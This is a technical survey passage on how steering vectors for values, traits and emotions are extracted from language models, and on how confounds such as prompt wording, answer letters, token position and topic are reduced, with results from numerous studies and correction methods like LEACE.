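Han and colleagues also sorted neurons, the individual units inside each layer, by whether their output lay near the shared axis or the difference axis. Amplifying the shared neurons raised Qwen's questionnaire scores by 1.44 points on average, compared with 0.86 for neurons specific to prompting and 0.39 for those specific to unprompted expression. To find out what the neurons respond to, they had GPT-4o-mini summarize the passages that activated each one most.

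The neurons specific to unprompted expression tended to respond to situations that accompany a value, even when the text didn't name it. These situations included personal projects and overcoming setbacks for achievement, and community events and festivals for tradition. The neurons specific to prompting more often responded to the value's keywords, such as "danger" and "warning" for security. One would expect this difference if the unprompted vectors contain topics and the prompted vectors contain the instruction's wording.

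However, only about 5% to 9% of the selected neurons had an identifiable connection to a value, and many responded to things like proper names or formatting. Some shared neurons also respond to topics. For example, one of the leading shared neurons for hedonism responds to descriptions of preparing food.

### Persona vectors and opposed prompts

Another option is to prompt both sets of responses, using opposite instructions. Chen and colleagues took this approach in 2025 when they introduced persona vectors, which are used to monitor and control character traits in language models. The method needs only a trait's name and a short description. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a language model turns these into pairs of system prompts, one to elicit the trait and one to suppress it.

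*Steering at the Source* (2026) gives the usual numbers, which are five pairs of prompts and 20 questions. The model answers every question under every prompt, producing 200 responses. In later versions such as *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction* (2026), a judge scores each response for the trait and for coherence. The vector is again a difference in means.

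Using the same questions cancels their topics, which Han and colleagues' sorting doesn't do. Both sides have a system prompt, so the presence of one cancels too. If the model obeys both prompts equally well, so does obedience. Writing *k*⁺ and *k*⁻ for the average shifts from obeying the two prompts, and *e*⁺ and *e*⁻ for the shifts from their wording, the contrast is

$$v = (g^+ - g^-) + (k^+ - k^-) + (e^+ - e^-)$$

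where *g*⁺ and *g*⁻ are the shifts from expressing and suppressing the value.

Differences in the prompts' wording rarely cancel out. *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026) applies the pipeline to styles of reasoning, and one of its pairs contrasts "Respond like a strategic planner" with "Do not plan or outline". The first prompt assigns a role and the second forbids an action, so the vector could include role-play and negation as well as planning. For a value such as security, a researcher could instead prompt the model to respond as a person who puts security first and then as a person who puts freedom first. These prompts have the same grammar, but they introduce a rival value, which is also a problem with matched pairs.

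Models also often follow opposing instructions to different degrees. A model trained to be helpful and careful will probably follow an instruction to care about others more fully than an instruction not to care. Han and colleagues' comparison with two published persona vectors is consistent with a component left over from prompting. The table gives the cosine similarities.

| Value vector | Altruism persona | Forgiveness persona |
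|---|---|---|
| Benevolence, unprompted | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| Benevolence, prompted | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Power, unprompted | 0.03 | −0.21 |
| Power, prompted | 0.23 | 0.09 |

Benevolence is closer than power to both altruism and forgiveness, as expected. But prompting brings power closer to both traits, which is hard to explain by the meaning of power. The shift more likely comes from something that prompted vectors have in common, although two traits and two values are too few to establish this.

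Filtering both sets to keep only the responses that follow their prompts can reduce unequal obedience. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) describes filtering as necessary for the difference in means to give a meaningful direction.

But filtering can also reintroduce a difference in topic between the positive and negative responses. Suppose the model disregards security when a user asks about leaving a steady job, but refuses to when the question is about a child near a swimming pool. The filter would drop the negative response to the pool question and keep the positive one, so child safety would appear only among the positive responses. Dropping both responses to a question whenever either one fails prevents this.

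Sometimes too few responses remain to extract a direction. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) found that the standard procedure could not extract some trait directions from a model, although a vector from a related fine-tuned version could supply them. A value that a model's training strongly favours might cause the same difficulty, because the model has to argue against that value to produce the negative responses.

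Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding How Value Neurons Shape the Generation of Specified Values in LLMs*, used opposed prompts for Schwartz's four broader groups of values. Each prompt contains a description of a value or its reverse, followed by a question about an everyday situation. They looked for neurons that were active at least 3 percentage points more often with one kind of description than with the other. In most comparisons, changing those neurons' activity shifted the values in the model's answers more than changing neurons found by three other methods did.

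However, Su and colleagues' formula adds up each neuron's activity over the input, which includes the description. A neuron that responds to the word "tradition" could qualify without affecting the model's choice. The persona pipeline avoids this direct effect by averaging activations over the response alone, but the instruction still influences them through the model's attention to earlier text.

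### Reducing the instruction's share

A researcher who has to prompt the model to get enough examples can delete the instructions before recording activations. The model writes its responses with the instructions, then processes the questions and responses again without them. This removes the instructions' direct effect on the activations, but not their effects on the response text, such as repeated keywords or an exaggerated tone. The method therefore works best with instructions that don't name the value.

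*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* replaces the instruction with a third-person description of a character named Alex, then asks what Alex would do in a given situation. It does this because it studies base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions. The response still has to be consistent with the description. Using a base model may not remove the common prompting component either, because Han and colleagues found that this component had a similar effect in a base model.

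The cleanest option combines unprompted responses with matching by query. The researcher samples several uninstructed responses to each query, keeps only the queries that produce both kinds, and averages the differences within queries. There is then no instruction, and every query contributes equally to both sides. If a response expresses the value with probability *p*, the chance that *n* responses include both kinds is

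$$1 - p^n - (1-p)^n$$

With ten responses per query, this is about 40% when *p* is 0.05 and about 10% when *p* is 0.01. Even at 10%, a pool the size of Han and colleagues' would leave roughly 2,500 queries.

Responses to the same query can still differ in length, format and specific advice, so the researcher has to compare the sets for these features, as with any matched pairs. The remaining queries are also ones where the model sometimes expresses the value and sometimes doesn't. A vector extracted from them may not represent the value well in conversations where the model always expresses it. For those conversations, prompted responses may be the only source of contrast.

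## Keeping answer labels and positions out of the direction

Sorting free responses by value takes many samples and a reliable judge, but multiple-choice questions need neither. In contrastive activation addition (CAA), the two texts in a pair differ only in the final answer letter, so topic, wording and length cancel out. Scoring only requires comparing the probabilities of two letters.

Activations at or just before the answer also represent the answer's letter. If the answer that favours security is usually A, the direction will partly represent "A".

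### How the letter gets in

When Panickssery and colleagues plotted activations at the answer token, they could always separate the A answers from the B answers, whatever the behaviour. Let ℓ be the shift from B to A, and *g* the shift due to the value. A pair with A as the positive answer then differs by *g* + ℓ, and a pair with B as the positive answer by *g* − ℓ. If A is positive in a share *p* of the pairs, the difference in means is

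$$v = g + (2p - 1)\,\ell$$

Reading one token earlier doesn't solve the problem, because the model is about to write its answer even though the text doesn't contain it yet. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, studied when information about the answer appears, using four-option science questions and two models of 3 and 8 billion parameters. Right after the last option, a linear classifier could already identify the option the model would choose. To test whether it was detecting the option's position or its letter, they reassigned the letters and left the options in order. The classifier still identified the right position but failed on the new letters. In late layers near the answer, it identified the new letters but failed on position.

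A direction extracted from activations after the options can include the chosen option's position in the list, and one extracted just before the answer can include that option's letter.

### Freezing a direction and reassigning the letters

*What Does Activation Steering Control?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of a direction's effect depends on the answer letters. Its main data came from NormBank, a collection of judgments about whether conduct is taboo, normal or expected in a given situation. The texts are well matched. In one pair, someone cooks food on a boat, which is taboo for an engineer and expected for a chef.

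Each prompt described the situation, listed the options as A for taboo, B for normal and C for expected, and ended with "Answer:". Gao and colleagues recorded the activation at the last token, about three-quarters of the way through the layers, and computed a difference-in-means vector for each of three contrasts: taboo to normal, taboo to expected, and normal to expected. They used four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and up to 2,048 training pairs per contrast. Then they froze the vectors and reassigned the letters in the test questions, a procedure they call cross-encoding evaluation.

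With the original letters, where A means taboo and C means expected, adding the vector from taboo to expected should raise C relative to A. If the letters are then reassigned so that A means expected, B taboo and C normal, steering that follows the meaning should raise A relative to B. Steering that follows the original letters will still raise C relative to A, which moves the model away from "expected" and toward "normal".

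The table gives both effects, averaged over the models and contrasts, after subtracting the effect of random vectors of the same length. Each effect is a change in the log odds of one answer over another, so an effect of 4.63 multiplies the odds by about 100.

| Meaning of A, B, C | Effect on the original letters | Effect on the intended meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo, normal, expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
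| Expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| Normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| Normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| Taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| Expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |

The two effects are the same by definition with the original letters, so a test in that format can't separate them. The letter effect was larger under all five reassignments.

The table also allows a rough estimate of how much of the apparent gain followed the letters and how much followed the meaning. The estimate assumes that the two effects add up, are equally large in all three contrasts, and leave the third answer halfway between the other two. Under these assumptions, in the last three rows, which each swap only two labels, each effect's influence on the other's column cancels across the contrasts. Those rows average 3.63 for the letters and 0.92 for the meaning. The sum is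 4.55, close to the observed 4.63, so about four-fifths of the apparent gain followed the letters.

Reassigning letters leaves A in the first row of the list and C in the last, so the effect might come from the row rather than the letter. Gao and colleagues therefore also varied the row order and replaced A/B/C with X/Y/Z or 1/2/3, for 108 conditions in all. In every model, the effect depended more on the symbol's place in its series (C, Z or 3) than on its row. But it was much weaker with new symbols. In Mistral, it fell from 4.68 with A/B/C to 0.97 with X/Y/Z and 0.32 with digits, so most of it was specific to the letters used in extraction.

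Another steering method adjusts selected attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens, instead of the residual stream. In the three models where it worked at all, the letter effect again exceeded the meaning effect under every reassignment.

### A small component with nearly all of the effect

Gao and colleagues looked for the part of the vector responsible by calculating which small changes in the activation would most raise the model's score for one letter relative to another. They did this for many prompts and kept the 4 to 16 directions, depending on the model, that captured most of these changes. They then split each vector into the part lying in those directions and the remainder.

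The first part had only 15.4% of the vector's squared length but kept 96.3% of the letter effect. The remainder had the other 84.6% and kept 1.0% of the effect. A random vector of the same length, built from the same few directions, had little effect on the original letters, so the effect depends on exactly how the vector combines those directions.

A component with 15.4% of the squared norm has a cosine of only 0.39 with the whole vector. A researcher who found that cosine between the vector and a known letter direction might conclude that letters were a minor part of the vector, although they accounted for nearly all of its effect in this test. Removing the letter component didn't leave a clean norm direction, since the remainder moved the intended meaning even less than the full vector did.

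### Later layers and earlier tokens

Gao and colleagues repeated the extraction at four depths, with all vectors rescaled to the same length, and found the letter effect mainly in later layers. They measured the effect as a change in the difference between two answer probabilities, so their results aren't comparable with the log odds above.

| Depth | Gain with original letters | Letter effect after reassignment | Letter effect minus meaning effect |
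|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.238 | 0.065 | −0.061 |
| 62.5% | 0.241 | 0.130 | 0.098 |
| 75% | 0.305 | 0.215 | 0.236 |
| 87.5% | 0.171 | 0.160 | 0.208 |

At half depth, the meaning effect was larger than the letter effect. A researcher who chose the layer with the largest gain on the original letters would have picked 75% depth, where the direction depended most on letters. This is a strong reason against choosing a layer using questions in the same format as the training pairs.

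The choice of extraction token mattered even more. When Gao and colleagues extracted the vector at the end of the scenario, before the question and options, the letter effect fell from 0.218 to 0.004. But the meaning effect also fell, from 0.017 to 0.007, and steering hardly changed the answers. Rescaling the vector didn't help, and neither did adding it at the token where they had extracted it.

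Reading activations early therefore removed the confound but didn't yield a useful steering direction. Activations at that point may not yet encode a judgment of the conduct, since the prompt hasn't yet called for one. Gao and colleagues made this comparison only at three-quarter depth, so an earlier layer might work better. They also note that activations read early may contain information about the task that steering doesn't bring out. A direction extracted from them might still be useful for measurement, but this experiment didn't test that.

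### Cases where meaning won

The letter effect isn't always larger than the meaning effect. On Social Chemistry 101, where the task is to call an action bad, ok or good, the average meaning effect was larger under all five reassignments. On MNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, the letter effect was larger in three models, but the meaning effect was larger in Qwen every time. Qwen's meaning effect was also larger in the 108-condition test on NormBank, at 2.20 compared with 1.55 for the letter effect.

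The Social Chemistry result may have more to do with layers than with the task. For three of the four models in that test, Gao and colleagues used layers near the middle instead of at three-quarter depth, and middle layers had also favoured meaning on NormBank. The steering strength, prompts and pairing differed too. The pairs contrasted different actions instead of the same action in different situations, so the vectors could pick up more differences in content.

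Qwen's result on MNLI might reflect its skill at the task, since steering can't follow a distinction the model doesn't make. Without steering, Qwen was 61–83% accurate across the letter assignments, while Mistral was close to guessing. But Gemma was 64–67% accurate and still favoured the letters. On NormBank, keeping only the items a model answered correctly under all six assignments didn't change the overall result. Skill is at most part of the explanation, and a researcher has to run the test for each model and task.

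### When free text disagrees with multiple choice

A direction can also pass a test scored on answer letters and still fail in ordinary conversation. Gao and colleagues compared how the published CAA vectors for three behaviours affected multiple-choice answers and free replies in two Llama 2 chat models. Three language models rated the 918 replies from 0 to 10, and their ratings correlated at 0.93 with human ratings on a sample of 180. The two columns use different scales and steering strengths, so only their signs are comparable.

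| Behaviour | Change in multiple-choice log odds | Change in free-text rating |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | +3.3 | +1.60 |
| Refusal | +3.3 | −0.13 |
| Sycophancy | −0.5 | +1.11 |

On multiple choice alone, steering appears to work for refusal and fail for sycophancy, but free text gives the opposite result. The answer letters don't explain the refusal result, because swapping A and B changed the multiple-choice effect by no more than 10%. Panickssery and colleagues' own ratings had already shown the problem in the smaller model, whose free-text replies scored 4.60, 4.62 and 4.62 for refusal with multipliers of −1, 0 and 1.

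*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) found a similar split. Sycophancy ratings for free text rose from 1.35 with negative steering to 2.29 without steering and 2.77 with positive steering. Positive steering didn't raise refusal, and steering in either direction raised hallucination slightly. Choosing an option that describes refusal seems to differ from refusing, and choosing the option that favours tradition could likewise differ from giving traditional advice.

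### Balancing the letters

Setting *p* to one half removes ℓ from the average. Assigning the letters by coin flip brings *p* close to one half, but with 100 pairs, 2*p* − 1 will typically be about 0.1 above or below zero. If the letter shifts the activation ten times as far as the value does, and at right angles to it, an imbalance of 0.1 reduces the cosine similarity between the averaged direction and the value direction to 0.71. Using every question twice, with the letters swapped the second time, makes *p* exactly one half but doubles the computation.

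Gao and colleagues did the equivalent for three options by extracting a vector under each of the six possible letter assignments and averaging them. Averaging shortened the vectors by about a quarter, so the researchers rescaled the result to the original length. The influence of meaning then increased relative to that of the letters in all four models, and the letters still had slightly more influence only in Mistral.

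The gain with the original letters fell from 4.62 to 1.26. Most of this loss probably came from removing the letter effect, since multiplying the earlier estimate of 0.92 for meaning by about 1.3 for the rescaling gives an expected gain of about 1.2. When the model had to answer with the words "taboo", "normal" or "expected" instead of a letter, the balanced vector did better than the original (3.91 compared with 2.85).

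Balancing the training pairs, however, doesn't remove every effect of the letters. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) randomized the letters when they tested CAA on 40 datasets with two models in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. In several datasets, steering still moved almost half of the questions the wrong way. Much of the variation between questions often depended on whether the positive answer was A or B, or Yes or No in datasets with those options. The favoured letter changed from one dataset to the next.

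Even if a balanced vector carries no information about the letter on average, the model can still respond to it more strongly when the positive answer is B. Tan and colleagues call this steerability bias. It is separate from a model's ordinary preference for a letter, which affects the answer before any steering. Researchers should therefore report steering results separately for each letter, since an average over both may hide the fact that a vector works for only one.

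Balancing also doesn't remove any tendency of the model to give the positive answer a higher probability. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, averaged over the order of the options and still found that directions for correctness tracked which answer the model already gave a higher probability. Probes trained only on pairs of wrong answers, to pick the more probable one according to the model, could still select correct answers. In steering tests on Gemma-3-4B, a vector built to steer the model towards correct answers steered it towards the wrong one when the model had given that answer a higher probability before steering.

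A model trained to be careful probably prefers most answers that favour security, so a security vector could have the same fault. The remedy is to include equal numbers of pairs where the model prefers the positive answer and pairs where it prefers the negative one. This may be hard for values the model almost always supports.

### Choosing a token in free text

Free responses avoid answer letters, but they have no single obvious token to read. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) considers the last token before the response, the last token of the response, and an average over the response. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) found that the choice of token made a very large difference to steering performance across 512 concepts.

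*Where Steering Signals Come From* (Ye, Ran and colleagues, 2026) compared several sources of activations while keeping the steering method fixed. The target behaviors were mentioning a given thing, writing in a given style, refusing, and talking nonsense. The table gives the share of replies that were readable and showed the target behavior, averaged over three models.

| Text the model reads | Last token | Average over all tokens |
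|---|---|---|
| Instruction and question | 0.476 | 0.333 |
| Instruction, question and answer | 0.248 | 0.426 |
| Answer alone | 0.216 | 0.198 |

The best single token for steering was the last one before the response, where the model is about to carry out the instruction. Gao and colleagues found the letter effect at this same position in multiple-choice prompts, which makes it a bad place to separate a value from its answer format. In free text, the next word varies between responses, so it is less likely to coincide with the value.

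When the text included the instruction, the question and an answer, averaging worked much better than reading the last token. With the answer alone, both worked badly, and averaging was slightly worse. The table doesn't include the usual procedure for values, which keeps the question in context but averages only over the response. Averaging makes the vector depend less on any one upcoming word, but it adds information about whatever the responses discuss. It seems to work partly because it includes the state that precedes each next step. When Ye and colleagues removed that component from the vectors averaged over instruction, question and answer, success fell by 8 to 22 percentage points.

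They improved the state before the response by subtracting the activation for the same question and opening words without the instruction. For difference-in-means vectors, this raised success from 0.60 to 0.86 in Gemma, 0.35 to 0.55 in Llama and 0.58 to 0.73 in Qwen, compared with subtracting ordinary negative examples. The subtraction cancels the question and the chat format but not the presence of an instruction or the effect of obeying it, so using it for values would bring back the confounds of prompted responses.

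### Choosing a layer

Several studies support using middle layers. Panickssery and colleagues found that activations began to separate by behaviour about a third of the way through the model, and that a steering vector from layer 13 lost much of its effect when applied at around layer 17 of 32 or later. Tan and colleagues also chose layer 13 for the same model, and Han and colleagues found the strongest effects on Schwartz's questionnaire in middle layers. In Gao and colleagues' results, middle layers were also less tied to the answer letters, but using them lost about a fifth of the gain in the original format.

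Activations at middle layers still reflect the answer format. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) traced the choice of answer letter to between one and three middle layers at the last token. When the prompt used unusual letters such as Q and Z, some models favoured A, B, C or D until a late layer, then switched to the letters in the prompt. A researcher who has to use multiple-choice pairs should therefore balance the letters even when extracting from a middle layer, and choose the layer by testing on reassigned letters or free text.

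## Removing unwanted components from a finished vector

Researchers can't always rebuild the data behind a value vector, because they may have inherited the vector or the texts from someone else. They can then only try to remove the context from the vector. How well this works depends on what data they have, which could be labels for the confound, neutral text, labelled texts for other concepts, or only the two original sets of texts.

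### With labels for the confound

If someone has labelled each text as digital or not, the researcher can estimate the topic's term in the bias formula and subtract it:

$$v' = v - (p - q)\,\hat b$$

Here *b̂* is the estimate of *b*, the topic's shift, and *p* and *q* are the shares of the positive and negative texts that are digital. If effects add up, this leaves the value's full shift, even when the value's and topic's directions overlap.

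The estimate of the unwanted component has to come from texts with the same value label. In the 90/10 example, most digital texts express security and most others don't, so the two groups differ by 5*w* + 1.6*u* on average, and the 1.6*u* comes from the value difference. Comparing digital with other texts separately within the positive and negative sets gives the correct 5*w*. Removing this component from the vector leaves 2*u*.

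This estimate is noisy because it depends on the one text in ten that breaks the pattern. With 4,096 dimensions and 10,000 texts in each set, the correction raises the cosine with *u* from 0.44 to about 0.80. With 100 texts in each set, it lowers the cosine from 0.20 to about 0.13. A researcher with few texts would do better to estimate *b* from a large separate collection, such as value-neutral sentences about computers and about gardens.

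Projecting out the topic's direction removes everything along it, not only the confound's contribution. Changing a text's topic then no longer changes its score. Concept erasure is the same kind of operation applied to the activations, and the best-known linear method is LEACE (least-squares concept erasure). Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved that LEACE stops every linear classifier from detecting the labelled concept while changing the activations as little as possible.

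*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) writes out the general formula. LEACE rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, projects out the concept there, and scales back. For a yes-or-no confound it removes a single direction, and the formula reduces to

$$x' = x - \frac{d^\top \Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}{d^\top \Sigma^{-1} d}\; d$$

where *d* is now the average activation on digital texts minus the average on other texts, and Σ and μ are the covariance and mean of all the texts. In Haufe and colleagues' terms, LEACE measures the topic with a filter, Σ⁻¹*d*, and subtracts its pattern, *d*. Digital texts and other texts then have the same average. Applied to a difference-in-means vector, the formula loses μ, because both averages contain it.

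The table shows what each correction does to the 90/10 vector, ignoring noise.

| Correction | Result | Cosine with *u* |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2*u* + 4*w* | 0.45 |
| Projecting out *d*, estimated from the same texts | 0.65*u* − 0.21*w* | 0.95 |
| LEACE, fitted on the same texts | 0.67*u* − 0.16*w* | 0.97 |
| Subtracting the topic's contribution, estimated within each set | 2*u* | 1.00 |

The two middle methods greatly improve the direction, but they also remove two-thirds of the value's shift because *d* contains part of that shift. Steering would therefore need a larger multiplier.

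LEACE needs labels only for fitting, so it can clean activations from new, unlabelled texts. EleutherAI also describes a variant that uses each text's own label. It warns that this variant can make the concept easier for nonlinear classifiers to detect, even though linear classifiers can no longer detect it. This is harmless if researchers only average the cleaned activations, but not if they train a neural network on them.

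*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) points out that LEACE ignores the model's main task, and extends it by requiring the activations' covariance with a second label to stay the same. Using this extension here would be a mistake. If the second label is the value, that covariance is proportional to the difference-in-means vector, so the condition preserves the whole vector, including its topic component. The extension suits cases where the value labels aren't themselves confounded.

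LEACE has worked well on real confounds. *The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025) used it to remove information about documents' source and language from text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that summarize whole texts. Documents that had formed separate clusters then overlapped. The gains were larger where the confound was a dominant direction in the embeddings. Removing the leading principal component instead, which needs no labels, gave less consistent gains and badly damaged performance on a general benchmark.

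### The cost of removing too much

*Hidden not Deleted* (2026) shows that if a confound's direction has a cosine of ρ with the true value direction, projecting out the confound reduces the squared length of the value direction from 1 to 1 − ρ². With a cosine of 0.6, the value component keeps 80% of its length, and what remains points 37 degrees away from the true value direction (a cosine of 0.8).

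Whether the tilt is worth accepting depends on how much of the confound was in the vector. Let κ be the length of the confound's contribution divided by the length of the value's shift. If the confound is more common in the positive texts and ρ is positive, some trigonometry shows that projecting it out brings the vector closer to the value only when

$$\kappa > \frac{\rho}{1 - 2\rho^2}$$

| Cosine between confound and value (ρ) | Length kept, and cosine with the value afterwards | Projecting out helps when κ exceeds |
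|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.10 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| 0.6 | 0.80 | 2.14 |
| 0.8 | 0.60 | never |

In the 90/10 example κ is 2. If the topic had a cosine of 0.6 with security, the uncorrected vector would have a cosine of 0.81 with security and the projected vector 0.80, so even this severe imbalance wouldn't justify the projection. Subtracting only the topic's contribution avoids removing the part of the security direction that overlaps with the topic, which is a good reason to label the extraction texts when possible.

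The threshold applies when a researcher wants the value's own shift, usually for steering. The tilted vector may be better for measuring the value, as a linear discriminant can be.

A different linear map can remove the confound's direction and leave the value direction unchanged. *Hidden not Deleted* gives the formula, but the map stretches some other directions by a factor of at least 1/√(1 − ρ²), which is 1.25 when ρ is 0.6 and 7.1 when ρ is 0.99. To build the map, the researcher would also have to know the true value direction already.

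Erasing more features generally removes more directions from the representation. In an example from *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views* (2026), each coordinate of a representation has only a small covariance with the features to erase, yet LEACE reduces the whole representation to zero. This happens because LEACE removes a direction for any nonzero covariance, however small. Covariances estimated from real texts are almost never exactly zero, so each feature on a researcher's list normally removes one direction, whether or not it was a confound. It therefore makes sense to count how often each feature occurs in the two sets and erase only those with a real imbalance.

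Some of the damage appears only on inputs that never had the confound. In *SWORDBENCH*, Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) projected a concept out of image models' representations and checked whether a classifier got worse on images without the concept, an effect they call collateral damage. They also checked how well a vector still detected its own concept after they projected out others. A linear support vector machine, another kind of probe, separated the concepts best and gave the least overlapping directions, but those directions still caused some collateral damage, often more than directions from sparse autoencoders.

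Both measures also apply to values. After removing a digital direction from the activations, a researcher can test whether the security vector still separates texts about neighbours and whether the model still writes normally about neighbours.

### With neutral text only

Often nobody knows what the confounds are. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, dealt with this by removing whatever varies most in neutral text. They work at the AI company Anthropic and studied its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model wrote 12 short stories on each of 100 topics for each of 171 emotions, 205,200 in all. The researchers then took these steps:

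1. For each emotion, they averaged the activations over its stories, starting from the 50th token of each, by which point the emotion should be apparent.
2. They subtracted the average over all the emotions.
3. They ran emotionally neutral transcripts through the model and found the leading principal components of the activations, taking enough of them to explain 50% of the variance.
4. They projected these components out of every emotion vector.

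With the neutral components as the columns of *U*, the vector for emotion *e* is

$$v_e = (I - UU^\top)(\bar a_e - \bar a)$$

where *ā_e* is the emotion's average and *ā* the average over all emotions. Because every emotion has stories on the same 100 topics, the second step already cancels the topics' own shifts. Sofroniew and colleagues added the last two steps because things unrelated to emotion could still influence the readings.

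The extra steps smoothed out some token-to-token fluctuation, but the raw vectors gave the same qualitative findings. The vectors also responded most strongly to the parts of the stories that dealt with the emotion. Even so, Sofroniew and colleagues think some confounds from the dataset probably remain. The balanced set of stories was probably their main protection against confounds, and the projection was a refinement.

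Projection onto neutral text can remove a confound only if it varies a lot across the neutral texts. If all the neutral transcripts are dialogues, for example, the difference between dialogues and stories stays in the vector. The method also removes any part of the emotion that lies along the leading components, because it has no labels to distinguish the emotion from a confound.

The number of components needed to reach the 50% threshold depends on the model and layer. In the invented example with equal noise in 4,096 directions, it would take about 2,000 components, and removing them would on average cut the value's squared length in half. Real activations vary mostly along far fewer directions.

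*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) repeated the procedure on Google's Gemma 2 27B with newly generated stories and 500 neutral dialogues. The projection removed 18% of the emotion vectors' variance. The cleaned vectors reproduced much of the original structure, including a main axis from unpleasant to pleasant emotions that correlated with human ratings at 0.72, compared with 0.81 in the original.

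However, on ordinary text, at least 52% of the cleaned vectors had their highest readings on tokens whose form doesn't express any concept. When a document contained the word for the emotion, the highest reading fell on that word only 6.1% of the time. A researcher therefore can't confirm a cleaned vector's meaning by looking at which single tokens score highest. The vectors may still track the right thing, since Hollowell cites earlier work in which models summarized the sentiment of a passage at punctuation marks and names.

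van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, tested two smaller open models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, on two collections of stories, one written by each model. They used 40 neutral stories for the projection. The pleasantness axis appeared with both collections, with peak correlations of 0.72 to 0.83. The second axis, arousal, runs from calm to excited emotions, and it depended on who wrote the stories. Its correlation with human ratings never exceeded 0.21 with Apertus's stories but reached 0.41 and 0.45 with Gemma's.

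The result therefore still depended on the texts after the projection. Van der Ben and colleagues suspect that Gemma's stories vary more in intensity than Apertus's. If so, Apertus's stories contain too little of the signal, and removing components can't add it. Forty texts also yield at most 39 principal components, so they give a rough picture of how neutral text varies.

Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, compared raw and cleaned vectors on several measures. Using labelled online comments, they built vectors for eight emotions in two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters, and used 12,810 neutral comments for the projection. They also computed a general pleasantness direction by subtracting the average of the four negative emotions' vectors from the average of the four positive ones. The sentiment results in the table come from tweets.

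| Measure | 0.5B raw | 0.5B cleaned | 3B raw | 3B cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a text with the emotion scores higher than one without it | 0.616 | 0.883 | 0.611 | 0.891 |
| Cosine of pleasantness direction with a sentiment direction | 0.076 | 0.717 | 0.166 | 0.664 |
| Effect of steering for pleasantness on sentiment answers (log odds) | 0.112 | 0.393 | 0.276 | 1.214 |
| Accuracy of a sentiment classifier that uses the eight emotion scores | 88.7% | 88.0% | 90.7% | 90.1% |

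The first three measures improved greatly. The raw pleasantness direction had less steering effect than the strongest of 50 random directions, while the cleaned direction had more. But the sentiment classifier became slightly less accurate in both models, and accuracy also fell slightly on film reviews.

The neutral components explain much of this. At the layers Khan and colleagues chose, a single component accounted for 99.74% of the variance in neutral text in the smaller model and 99.12% in the larger. Even if a vector has only a small part along such a component, that component accounts for most of the variation in the vector's scores on neutral text. In the smaller model, it would account for at least 79% of that variation for a vector whose cosine with it was only 0.1.

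The classifier probably didn't need the cleaning because it combines eight scores. If all eight contain the same unwanted component, training can find weights that cancel it. A researcher who uses one vector at a time can't cancel it this way.

It is therefore useful to check first how much of the neutral variance the leading component explains. If it explains nearly all of it, projecting it out is likely to help and removes only one direction. If reaching the threshold takes hundreds of components, the researcher should compare the raw and cleaned vectors before relying on either, and report how much of the vector's squared length the projection removed.

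Neutral texts are also harder to identify for values than for emotions. A manual on fitting smoke alarms has no emotional tone, but it concerns safety. If the neutral texts include both such manuals and recipes, their leading components may contain part of the security direction, which the projection would then remove.

### With labelled texts for several concepts

A researcher who extracts all ten of Schwartz's values can also look for directions along which the texts for every value vary. These directions, such as topic, are unlikely to represent any single value. Xenos and colleagues use this idea in contrastive covariance steering, which needs labels for the concepts but not for the confounds.

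The method starts from the target concept's average minus the average of all the concepts' averages, which they call the grand mean. For a target *t*, call this difference δₜ. For every concept *c*, the matrix *S_c* records how far its texts lie from the grand mean in each direction:

$$S_c = \Sigma_c + \delta_c\delta_c^\top$$

The first term is the variation among the concept's own texts, and the second is the distance of their average from the grand mean. Xenos and colleagues then look for *k* directions at right angles, the columns of a matrix *W*, along which the target's texts spread widely and the other concepts' texts don't:

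$$\max_{W^\top W = I}\; \operatorname{tr}(W^\top A_t W), \qquad A_t = S_t - \frac{r}{C-1}\sum_{c \neq t} S_c$$

Here *C* is the number of concepts, and *r* sets how heavily variation in the other concepts counts against a direction. The solution consists of the *k* eigenvectors of *Aₜ* with the largest eigenvalues, so no training is necessary. The steering vector is the part of δₜ that lies in those directions:

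$$v_t = WW^\top \delta_t$$

Xenos and colleagues tested the method on a known confound. They took ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark, and sorted the instructions into five topics. They then drew two sets of texts of equal size, one balanced across topics and one with about 90% of its texts from a single topic. Scores range from 0 to 2 and combine how well the steered text expresses the concept, how well it follows the instruction and how fluent it is.

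| Vector | Data | Score | Cosine with the planted topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| δₜ without projection | Balanced | 0.565 | |
| δₜ without projection | Skewed | 0.306 | 0.849 |
| Contrastive covariance steering | Skewed | 0.543 | 0.071 |
| Known topic direction projected out | Skewed | 0.583 | |

The skew reduced the unprojected vector's score by 46%. The contrastive method recovered most of the loss without topic labels, and did nearly as well as projecting out the topic's actual direction. This is some of the most direct evidence that removing unwanted components from a finished vector can correct for a known confound, though it covers only ten concepts and a confound that the researchers chose.

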